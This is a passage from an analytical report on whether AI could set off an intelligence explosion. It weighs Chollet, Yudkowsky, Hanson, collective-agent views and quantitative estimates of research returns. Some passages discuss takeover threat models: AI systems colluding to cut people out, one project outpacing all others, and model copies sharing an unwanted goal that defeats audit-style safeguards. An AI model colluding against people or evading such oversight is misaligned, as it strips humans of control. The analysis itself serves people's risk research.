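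Changing the scale also doesn't reduce the computing that progress takes. If gaining 100 Elo points takes four times the computing, it still does when the gain is described in another way. An explosion needs two links, one from research to better AI and one from better AI back to research. When progress is measured by the odds of winning, the first link looks strong because the numbers rise quickly, but the second looks doubtful because a program with ten times the odds is hardly doing ten times the work. When it is measured in Elo, the points come slowly, but each may contribute a good deal to research.

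An explosion depends on how much a year's progress in AI speeds up the next year's research, and that is the same whatever scale is used to measure progress. So Thorstad hasn't shown that the returns are too low for an explosion. But he is right that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't shown they are high enough, which was his main complaint.

### Brains in jars

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created Keras, a popular programming library for neural networks, made a different case in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought believers in an explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that someone can improve without changing anything around it. In his view, intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, upbringing, culture and the problem being solved. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use it, and children who grow up without human company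 don't develop human intelligence. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability is in books, computers and other shared tools. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He began with Chollet's argument that general intelligence doesn't exist because, according to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and some methods can learn far more of them than others.

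He uses coin flips to show this. A rule that always gives a 73 per cent chance of heads is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After a couple of hundred flips it predicts that coin almost as well, and it also adapts to any other bias. A person is more general still. Shown heads, tails, tails over and over, a person soon predicts every flip, while Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance each time. Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, and so is the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that citing it was "not a promising sign", though he found "some valuable critiques" elsewhere in the essay.

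Chollet's point about surroundings is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky observes that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, which didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He adds that a system may need some experience, but not enough to hold progress back. His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could generate as much practice as it needed. A system that designs AI has to train and test its designs, which takes chips and time. AlphaGo Zero shows that a single system can overtake a civilisation's knowledge of one subject, but not that a system could do the same in AI research.

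Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. With so few people having the full set, natural selection can't build complex abilities that only a few people have. Einstein's brain was therefore a slightly different version of everyone else's, and the differences between people are little evidence of what a different design could do. This is a good reply to the argument about limits, but it isn't evidence that a much better design is achievable.

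Chollet's best argument comes from history. Self-improving systems are common, he wrote, and they don't explode. Robots build better robots, investors use their profits to make more, and science gives scientists better tools. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames bureaucracy and the fact that nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another, though he offers no measurements. He also points out that the world economy reinvests its output and has grown exponentially. That refutes Chollet's claim that such systems can't sustain exponential growth, although steady exponential growth is not an explosion.

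Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much thinking speed matters. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and guesses that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which means other constraints would cancel 95 per cent of the extra speed. Chollet also claims that only a whole civilisation could create superhuman AI. Yudkowsky replies that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, which shows that adding people does not reliably make a group think better.

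### Chollet's later views

Chollet has since put more weight on bottlenecks. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but argues that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He also said there that the growing number of scientific papers measures the resources science consumes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that current AI models become central to building new ones, but that adding computing and AI agents also adds waste and repetition.

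Chollet also designs tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. His ARC-AGI-3 test consists of game-like puzzles that a system has to work out as it goes. The best models scored below 1 per cent when it came out in early 2026. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that he would consider rapid improvement real progress towards artificial general intelligence. Such an improvement would weaken his 2017 description of AI as "hyper specialized", but not his argument about bottlenecks, since a model that learns new puzzles quickly may still have to wait for chips and experiments.

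### One ability or many

Anyone who describes intelligence as growing assumes that it is a single quantity. Forethought notes that researchers don't agree on what to measure, or on how to combine scores for different abilities into one number. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from the data and computing power it has. On that definition, developers could raise a model's score on every test by training it on more data, without making it more intelligent.

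Chalmers's version of the argument based on a single self-amplifying ability avoids this objection, because people can test programming or research ability without a theory of intelligence. But it works only if other important abilities rise along with that one, and AlphaGo Zero gives a reason to doubt that they would. Its skill amplified itself, because each stronger version gave the next a stronger opponent to learn from, but it became superhuman only at Go.

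Something similar could happen to today's models. Forethought attributes much of their recent progress to training on tasks with answers that a computer can check. On other tasks, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts part of this argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

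Human history gives some support to Chalmers. Humans did not evolve to reach the Moon, as Yudkowsky notes, but the abilities they evolved were general enough to get them there. Experiments will have to show whether AI research ability is as general, and it may be only partly so. Superhuman programming and engineering would change a great deal even if other abilities lagged behind.

### Improbable extremes and credible bursts

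The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a position between the two sides. Its abstract accepts that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but argues that recursive self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, enough to affect safety within a short time.

Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He objects to the claim that growth could continue through many orders of magnitude.

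A short burst doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles in two years, and each further doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, then take roughly 32 years. Now suppose AI makes all the research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The same ten doublings take a little over three years. Each doubling still takes longer than the one before, so this is not an intelligence explosion, but people would have about three years to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken three decades.

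## The view that an explosion would be collective

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next explosion to happen in mixed societies of people and AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. All three belong to a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. Good's followers and their critics mostly argue about how far a machine could improve itself. Evans and colleagues call the picture behind that argument "almost certainly wrong", because it assumes a single mind that either far surpasses us or fails to.

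### From primate groups to trillions of agents

Evans and colleagues start from a view close to Chollet's, that human intelligence is already collective. They conclude that it is unclear what a machine would have to beat to exceed the human level.

They then argue that each earlier jump in intelligence created a new social unit rather than upgrading the individual brain. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover it all, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could run a system of grain accounts without understanding what it did for the economy.

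On this view, large language models are the next step in the same series, because developers train them on the written record of human social life. Evans and colleagues add that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, get some of their accuracy from simulating debates between viewpoints.

In the last step, Evans and colleagues describe how a society of agents could grow. An agent with a hard task can start copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same, so groups form inside groups and dissolve once they have solved the problem. People take part in changing roles, and one person may direct many agents or one agent may serve many people. Evans and colleagues see early signs of this in OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, and Moltbook, a social network where agents interact.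 They imagine eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

The essay contains no growth model and doesn't estimate how much any of these steps raised intelligence, so its argument depends on its historical examples. The primate example draws on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primate species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. This example is weaker than it looks, because even if group life caused the growth, it was individual brains that grew. Writing and law are much better examples, because they appeared too quickly for brains to have changed much.

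Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did. Writing, for example, took thousands of years to spread, and it did not speed up the invention of its own successor in the way Good had in mind. When they write that the explosion "is already here", they mean that new kinds of group have appeared, but they don't show that progress is speeding up further progress.

### The global brain

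Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, has defended a similar idea for three decades. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen wrote a paper on the World Wide Web as a "super-brain" (listed in CLEA's *Global brain and the future information society*). *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) describes a network of all the people on the planet, together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. In his account, the network makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas, though no person, organisation or machine controls it.

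In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) accepts that technology will bring about an explosion of intelligence, but argues that the resulting intelligence will be spread across all people and their artefacts. He calls this scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it to counter fears of superintelligent robots.

Heylighen's description of the global brain is too broad. It would still fit if one company built an overwhelmingly capable machine and connected it to the internet, because the network as a whole would have become more intelligent. A claim that the explosion will be collective needs to exclude some outcome, and the most useful one to exclude is one project getting far ahead of all the others. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about that possibility in 2008.

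### One project or many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from that debate. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local" rise in capability, meaning one that would take weeks or hours and happen inside one AI project. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, quotes his explanation of "fast".

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at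 improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson applied this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture (its most basic design choices) from its content (the many small features and pieces of knowledge that developers can add or swap). If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content through common standards, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. A runaway project would need big architectural insights that others lack. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times better, and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

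Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could trade content at all. He argued that two systems with different designs will store the idea of an apple in different internal languages, so it is usually easier for a new system to learn from scratch. Hanson replied that this was true of academic prototypes, but that commercial developers work hard to make their products compatible.

Developments since then favour Hanson's view that AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, since today's models learn from an enormous stock of human writing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also attributes most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, and only a minority to breakthroughs. But Yudkowsky's point about internal languages still has some force. Copies of one model can pool even the raw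 signals they learn from, while different models mostly have to exchange text and code, so sharing is easiest within a single project.

Accelerating growth also makes a small lead much more important, as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues for national economies. If two AI projects follow the hyperbolic curve from the table of growth types and one starts 10 per cent ahead, the leader is 22 per cent ahead after five years and 11 times as capable as the other after nine. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the lead would stay at 10 per cent.

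The main objection is that a project that falls behind can copy the leader. How much this helps depends on how long copying takes and how fast the leader improves. If the leader's ability doubles every year, a rival six months behind has 71 per cent of it. If it doubles every month, the same rival has less than 2 per cent. The sharing Hanson describes would have to speed up along with AI research to keep the projects close in ability. That might happen if AI systems can quickly reproduce one another's methods, but companies that see an explosion coming would also have more reason to keep their methods secret.

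### Superintelligence as an organisation

In the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, recursive self-improvement, and the coordination of many agents. Any of these could happen alongside the others. By their definition, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies, so a collective could meet their definition.

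They describe two ways to organise a collective of AI agents. In an agent economy, prices and auctions coordinate agents that each pursue their own aims, and nobody has to understand the whole system. A centralised collective might consist of copies of one agent working towards one outcome. Human organisations need layers of managers because a leader can talk to only a few people, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. A fully automated company might then have aims and beliefs that differ from those of the agents inside it.

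The number of agents could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would give a ten-billion-fold increase, so for every agent that can run today, there could be more agents than there are people. Larger models would use up some of the increase, but the trillions of agents in the *Science* essay are at least not absurd.

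It is much less certain that so many agents would think better than a few. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from their members' different skills. A thousand copies of one model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it "an open research question" how far near-identical language models, perhaps with different instructions, can also gain from diversity. They write that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial and that the efficiency gains often come from parallel work. This is a serious gap in the *Science* essay, because an agent that splits into copies produces a group of near-identical models.

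Genewein and colleagues also explain how cooperation could become a feedback loop. Specialisation saves effort, the group uses what it saves to grow, and a larger group can support narrower specialists, who save more. Suppose each round of specialisation frees a tenth of a group's computing power, and the group uses it to run new members. The group then grows exponentially. If larger groups free a larger share, growth is faster than exponential, but if coordinating the new members uses up the savings, growth stops. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether this loop will matter much for AI.

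Their comparison with human evolution raises a further problem for the historical argument. Genes change slowly, so people's recent gains had to come from culture and cooperation. Developers can rewrite an AI system's code within days, and Genewein and colleagues think that better designs could contribute far more to AI than genetic change has contributed to human abilities since our species appeared. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, arguing that people have used science to improve science while their brains have stayed the same. People may have become more capable through society because they had no quick way to redesign themselves. AI developers can improve both the agents and the society, and human history is little help in predicting which will add more capability.

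### Do agent societies resemble a new kind of organism?

Evans and colleagues compare the coming change to a major evolutionary transition. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed this idea to describe events in which separate living things combined into a larger one, as when single cells formed animals or solitary insects formed colonies with sterile workers.

The clearest mark of such a transition is that the parts lose the ability to reproduce alone. The ancestors of a skin cell lived and multiplied by themselves, but a skin cell leaves lasting descendants only through the body it belongs to. Something must also suppress conflict among the parts, since a part that multiplies in ways that harm the others can destroy the whole, as cancer does. Growing from one fertilised egg limits conflict within an animal, because its cells share nearly all their genes and have little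 to gain by competing. Honeybee workers limit conflict in the colony by eating eggs that other workers lay. Many transitions also bring a division of labour and a new way to pass on information.

| Mark | Copies of one model | People and agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Parts stop reproducing alone | Largely met: the developer controls the model and the chips | Not met: people have children, and rival developers train their own models |
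| Conflict is suppressed | Partly met: copies share a design, but their users may want opposite things | Partly met, through laws and contracts |
| Labour is divided | Weakly met so far | Met |
| Information passes on in a new way | Met: a copy can inherit another's entire memory | Partly met: people still rely mostly on language |

Copies of one model come closest to the biological pattern, but they are the least like the varied society that Evans and colleagues describe. Evans and colleagues want agents that can split at will, and they write that "conflict is not a bug but a resource". In an animal, cells that divided at will and fought one another would be a disease. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) has a related difficulty, because Heylighen expects people to become both more tightly integrated and more independent, whereas an animal's cells gave up their independence.

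The analogy also counts against the conclusion that Evans and colleagues draw. A completed transition turns a society into an individual, as when cells became one animal. If AI agents went through the same process, the result could be the single large mind that they dismiss. A city is a good image for the outcome they want, but a city has not gone through this kind of transition.

The collective view has one precedent. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith ended their list of major evolutionary transitions with the change from primate to human societies, although people still reproduce as individuals. They included it because language was a new way to pass on information. Societies of agents might qualify for the same reason, since no earlier society could copy a member's whole memory. But even with a new way to pass on information, the members could either merge into one actor or remain many.

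### Chimpanzees, researchers and copies

One objection is that no number of chimpanzees could do calculus. Yudkowsky put this in terms of the fourfold difference in brain size, arguing that "four chimps do not equal one human". Chimpanzees live in groups, so social life alone isn't enough to start the cultural ratchet, and something about the individual had to change too.

Evans and colleagues could answer that no human brain would invent calculus alone either, since Newton and Leibniz built on centuries of mathematics. Both sides are right, because human discoveries need both a capable brain and a culture that supplies it with knowledge. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Hanson's later view is that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear difference in its architecture. If so, small changes in individuals made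 a huge difference to what groups could do. A modest improvement in AI models might do the same for groups of agents. Anyone trying to build a powerful collective would therefore still have good reason to improve its members.

Yudkowsky also argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred could do in a century, though both add up to ten thousand years of work. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and for these a faster or cleverer agent may be worth more than a thousand extra agents.

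Another objection is that many copies of one model could amount to a single actor. If a million copies pursue the same goal and share what they learn, a government or rival company dealing with them would in practice face something very like a single opponent. The copies could act together in this way without sharing a mind, and whether they would also share one depends on what a mind requires.

In their *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues doubt that developers can control billions of agents by correcting each model, as a parent corrects a child. As safeguards, they propose digital versions of courts, markets and bureaucracies, in which an agent's role matters more than its identity. For example, a labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. They compare this with a courtroom, which works whoever the judge is. But a courtroom also relies on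 the judge and the lawyers being different people. If copies of one model filled all the roles, they might share the same blind spot or unwanted goal, and the audit would then miss any discrimination. Evans and colleagues do ask for government systems with distinct values, but instructions alone may not make them distinct enough, so the proposal probably needs models that different developers have trained in different ways.

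### An explosion without a single mind

None of this makes an explosion less likely. The growth equations apply to a billion machines as well as to one, and Solomonoff's equation was about a whole community of researchers. Evans and colleagues accept that intelligence may become "radically more powerful". Hanson wrote in 2008 that historical trends were a reason to watch for economic growth to become a hundred or a thousand times faster within the next century. If the world economy doubles every sixteen years, growth a hundred times faster would double it about every two months.

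Some sceptics think that ideas become too hard to find, or that chips and experiments will hold research back. Their objections apply to the collective view as well as to Good's, because a society of agents needs computing power and experimental results just as a single machine does.

The collective view is also less reassuring than its supporters suggest. Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single supreme machine will lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. But if a society of agents doubled its abilities every few months, governments would have as little time to react as with one machine. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't leave one another behind than that they won't, as a group, leave people behind. He thought that if the systems did not care about people, they could easily agree to cut people out.

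Hanson answered that AI systems would need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that turning on people would put those institutions at risk. His answer is convincing as long as people and AI systems depend on the same courts, contracts and markets, but it is much weaker if AI systems can build their own institutions that work without us.

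## Whether research gets harder faster than AI adds researchers

An intelligence explosion needs AI to add to research faster than research gets harder, whether the AI is one machine or many. The best-known measurements of how fast research gets harder are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so money spent on equipment counts as extra researchers.

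The eighteen-fold figure Thorstad used against Bostrom comes from their study of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held roughly steady between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose eighteen-fold, so research productivity halved about every ten years. By this measure, a team that could double transistor counts in two years in 1971 would have needed 36 years in 2014.

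This fall doesn't show that a feedback loop would die out. Over the same period, research effort doubled a little more than four times and the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort, or *r*. If doubling the number of transistors had also doubled the research force, a ratio of five would have made progress accelerate sharply. But transistors couldn't do chip research themselves, and progress kept its pace only because companies kept spending more.

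AI could make research effort grow much faster. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of people. But part of that growth comes from new chips. In a software-driven explosion, better software alone would have to add AI researchers faster than research gets harder.

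### The equation behind *r*

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reduce this question to a short calculation. Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a form of equation that Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then

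d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to read:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help, with each doubling of *E* multiplying the growth rate by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Doubling *A* with the same researchers divides the growth rate by 2^β, so if β is 1, each doubling takes a fixed team twice as long as the last.

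Growth stays steady when the two effects cancel, which happens when *A* doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *E*. So *r* equals λ/β, and dividing the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of research effort during a period of steady growth gives an estimate of it.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If an improvement in software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality:

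*E* = *k* · *A*

where *k* is a constant. Some improvements make training more efficient instead, which gives a developer better researchers rather than more of them. To keep the equation simple, Chan and colleagues assume that the value of these researchers also rises in proportion to *A*, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Putting *k* · *A* in place of *E* gives

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(λ−β)

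where *c* stands for *k*^λ. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the loop accelerates. This is the same as *r* being above 1. If the two exponents are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, each percentage gain takes longer than the one before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the accelerating and fading cases in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*

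The equation is the general growth equation from the start of this report, with 1 + λ − β as the exponent *p*. Like any singular equation, it has to fail somewhere. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to drop below 1 eventually, because software can get only so much out of a chip, but they don't know how far away that limit is.

### Estimating *r* from published papers

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 post for Epoch AI by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly software in each field has improved. For example, if this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, software quality has tripled.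 They measured input by counting papers in a database of academic research, as a stand-in for researchers.

The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which suggests that fully automated AI research would accelerate, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which the loop would fade.

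Even these wide intervals depend on little data. For each field, Ho and Whitfill had a single average rate of software progress, not a yearly record. They used a Bayesian method, which combines data with prior assumptions, and with so little data the assumptions have more influence on the result. The number of papers is also a rough measure of research. For example, language models make heavy use of residual connections, which pass signals past some layers of a neural network. This idea owes a great deal to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out.

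### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

To see how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly training has become more efficient. Each doubling makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Because each doubling takes less time than the last, the 8.5 doublings take about 17 months in total. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

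The table shows how many months each doubling takes in this case and two others. In the middle column, λ equals β. In the last column, β is still 1.01 but λ is only 0.71, so *r* is about 0.7.

| Doubling of software quality | *r* ≈ 1.4 | *r* = 1 | *r* ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4.5 | 23.8 |
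| All nine together | 17.3 | 40.5 | 107.0 |

If *r* is 0.7, progress slows but never stops. Its pace halves after about 19 months and falls to a tenth of its starting level after nearly 15 years.

When *r* = 1.4, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's after 17 months, but the progress up to then is less dramatic than that figure suggests. After a year the pace is still less than three times today's. Over the whole 17 months software becomes about 370 times better, which would have taken a little over three years at a constant pace. The equation reaches infinity less than two months later, so most of the explosion happens near the end of the curve, where the equation is least reliable.

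The 17-month figure also depends on poorly measured numbers. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Ho and Whitfill write that their data can't pin down λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which they consider unrealistic. Jones's original model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1, because researchers working at the same time tend to duplicate one another's work. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged and lowers λ to a believable 0.70, but the tenfold speed-up then takes 32 months instead of 17.

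### How many researchers AI could add

The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues think the jump could be large, because one company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers.

This figure comes from dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that AI systems could generate in a day by the number that a day's research takes. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. That gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a day's research taking ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many.

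This calculation assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI would devote all its capacity to research, though the company needs much of it to serve customers. And it leaves out the computing power that the researchers would need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's 2024 budget included a billion dollars for research computing, which would give each of 20 million researchers 50 dollars a year for experiments.

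We cannot use the growth equation to predict how much a workforce of this size would speed up research. If a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 2 million and λ is 1.40, then under the equation progress becomes about 16,000 times faster, and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. Ho and Whitfill point out that researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish, however many there were. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell traces the problem to the standard models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. He finds this implausible for very large numbers of researchers, though he still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion.

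Chan and colleagues defend a large jump with the reverse case. If today's AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, progress would probably slow dramatically. That is likely, but it doesn't follow that adding researchers would speed progress up to the same degree, because with a fixed stock of chips, the first thousand researchers may find most of the experiments worth running.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of the 22 authors, had treated the jump separately in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They first argued that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will become much faster. They then used *r* to assess whether progress would keep accelerating. They judged that the evidence, though limited, favours a feedback loop strong enough to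 overcome diminishing returns.

The first step can matter even if the second fails. If automation makes research ten times faster at once but *r* is only 0.7, the pace then falls steadily and returns to today's level after about a year and a half. By that time, software is more than 2,000 times better than at the start, compared with 370 times better in the 17-month example, where *r* was 1.4 and there was no jump. For the first year or two, the size of the jump could matter more than whether *r* is above 1.

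### Why *r* could be lower

The estimates of *r* come from years in which AI developers were also buying far more chips. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from those chips or depended on them. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains with little. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers might make fewer discoveries of this kind, and *r* would be lower than the historical estimates.

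A second estimate by Ho and Whitfill does count computing power as part of the research effort. They made it because the number of papers is a poor measure of AI research, much of which consists of people training models. In their figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Across the field, the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it takes up roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If staff get the remaining third, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than training efficiency, so *r* is about 0.96.

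A software-driven explosion would add researchers without adding chips, so only labour, which makes up a third of the research effort, would grow. Ho and Whitfill find that every estimate of *r* must then be divided by three, under a standard formula in which extra labour can partly make up for missing chips. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimate for OpenAI falls to about 0.3. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

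This correction is the strongest reason to doubt the 17-month example, which uses the uncorrected values. Chan and colleagues state that their calculation ignores limits on computing power, which they discuss separately. How large the correction should be depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gets opposite answers depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

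### Why *r* could be higher

Most estimates of *r* measure only the efficiency of the main training run. They leave out later improvements from post-training, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at greater length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improves efficiency by a further factor of three each year.

Counting post-training gains would raise the OpenAI estimate of *r* from 0.96 to about 1.9, because software would be improving ninefold a year instead of threefold, which is twice as many doublings for the same research effort. Dividing by three to account for the fixed stock of chips would then lower *r* to about 0.6, so post-training alone wouldn't bring the estimate back above the threshold unless this correction for computing power is also too severe.

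Ho and Whitfill give another reason why *r* could be higher. Researchers at AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where staff and computing power probably grow more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth in research effort without changing the measured progress, and so would raise *r*.

The estimates of *r* are based on how cheaply a developer can train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how cheaply the developer can run one. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, partly because of better hardware. If better software has reduced running costs faster than training costs, *r* could be higher for running costs.

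None of these measures captures what most people mean by intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. Forethought says mathematical models of this kind show a "labour explosion" and suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Chan and colleagues think one brilliant researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones. If so, better AI models would add more to research than the equation assumes. But Ho and Whitfill also say that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so each doubling of research effort would seem to produce less progress if researchers measured progress by intelligence.

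### Adding hardware to the loop

Software might not have to reach the threshold by itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two feedback loops: progress in one kind of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

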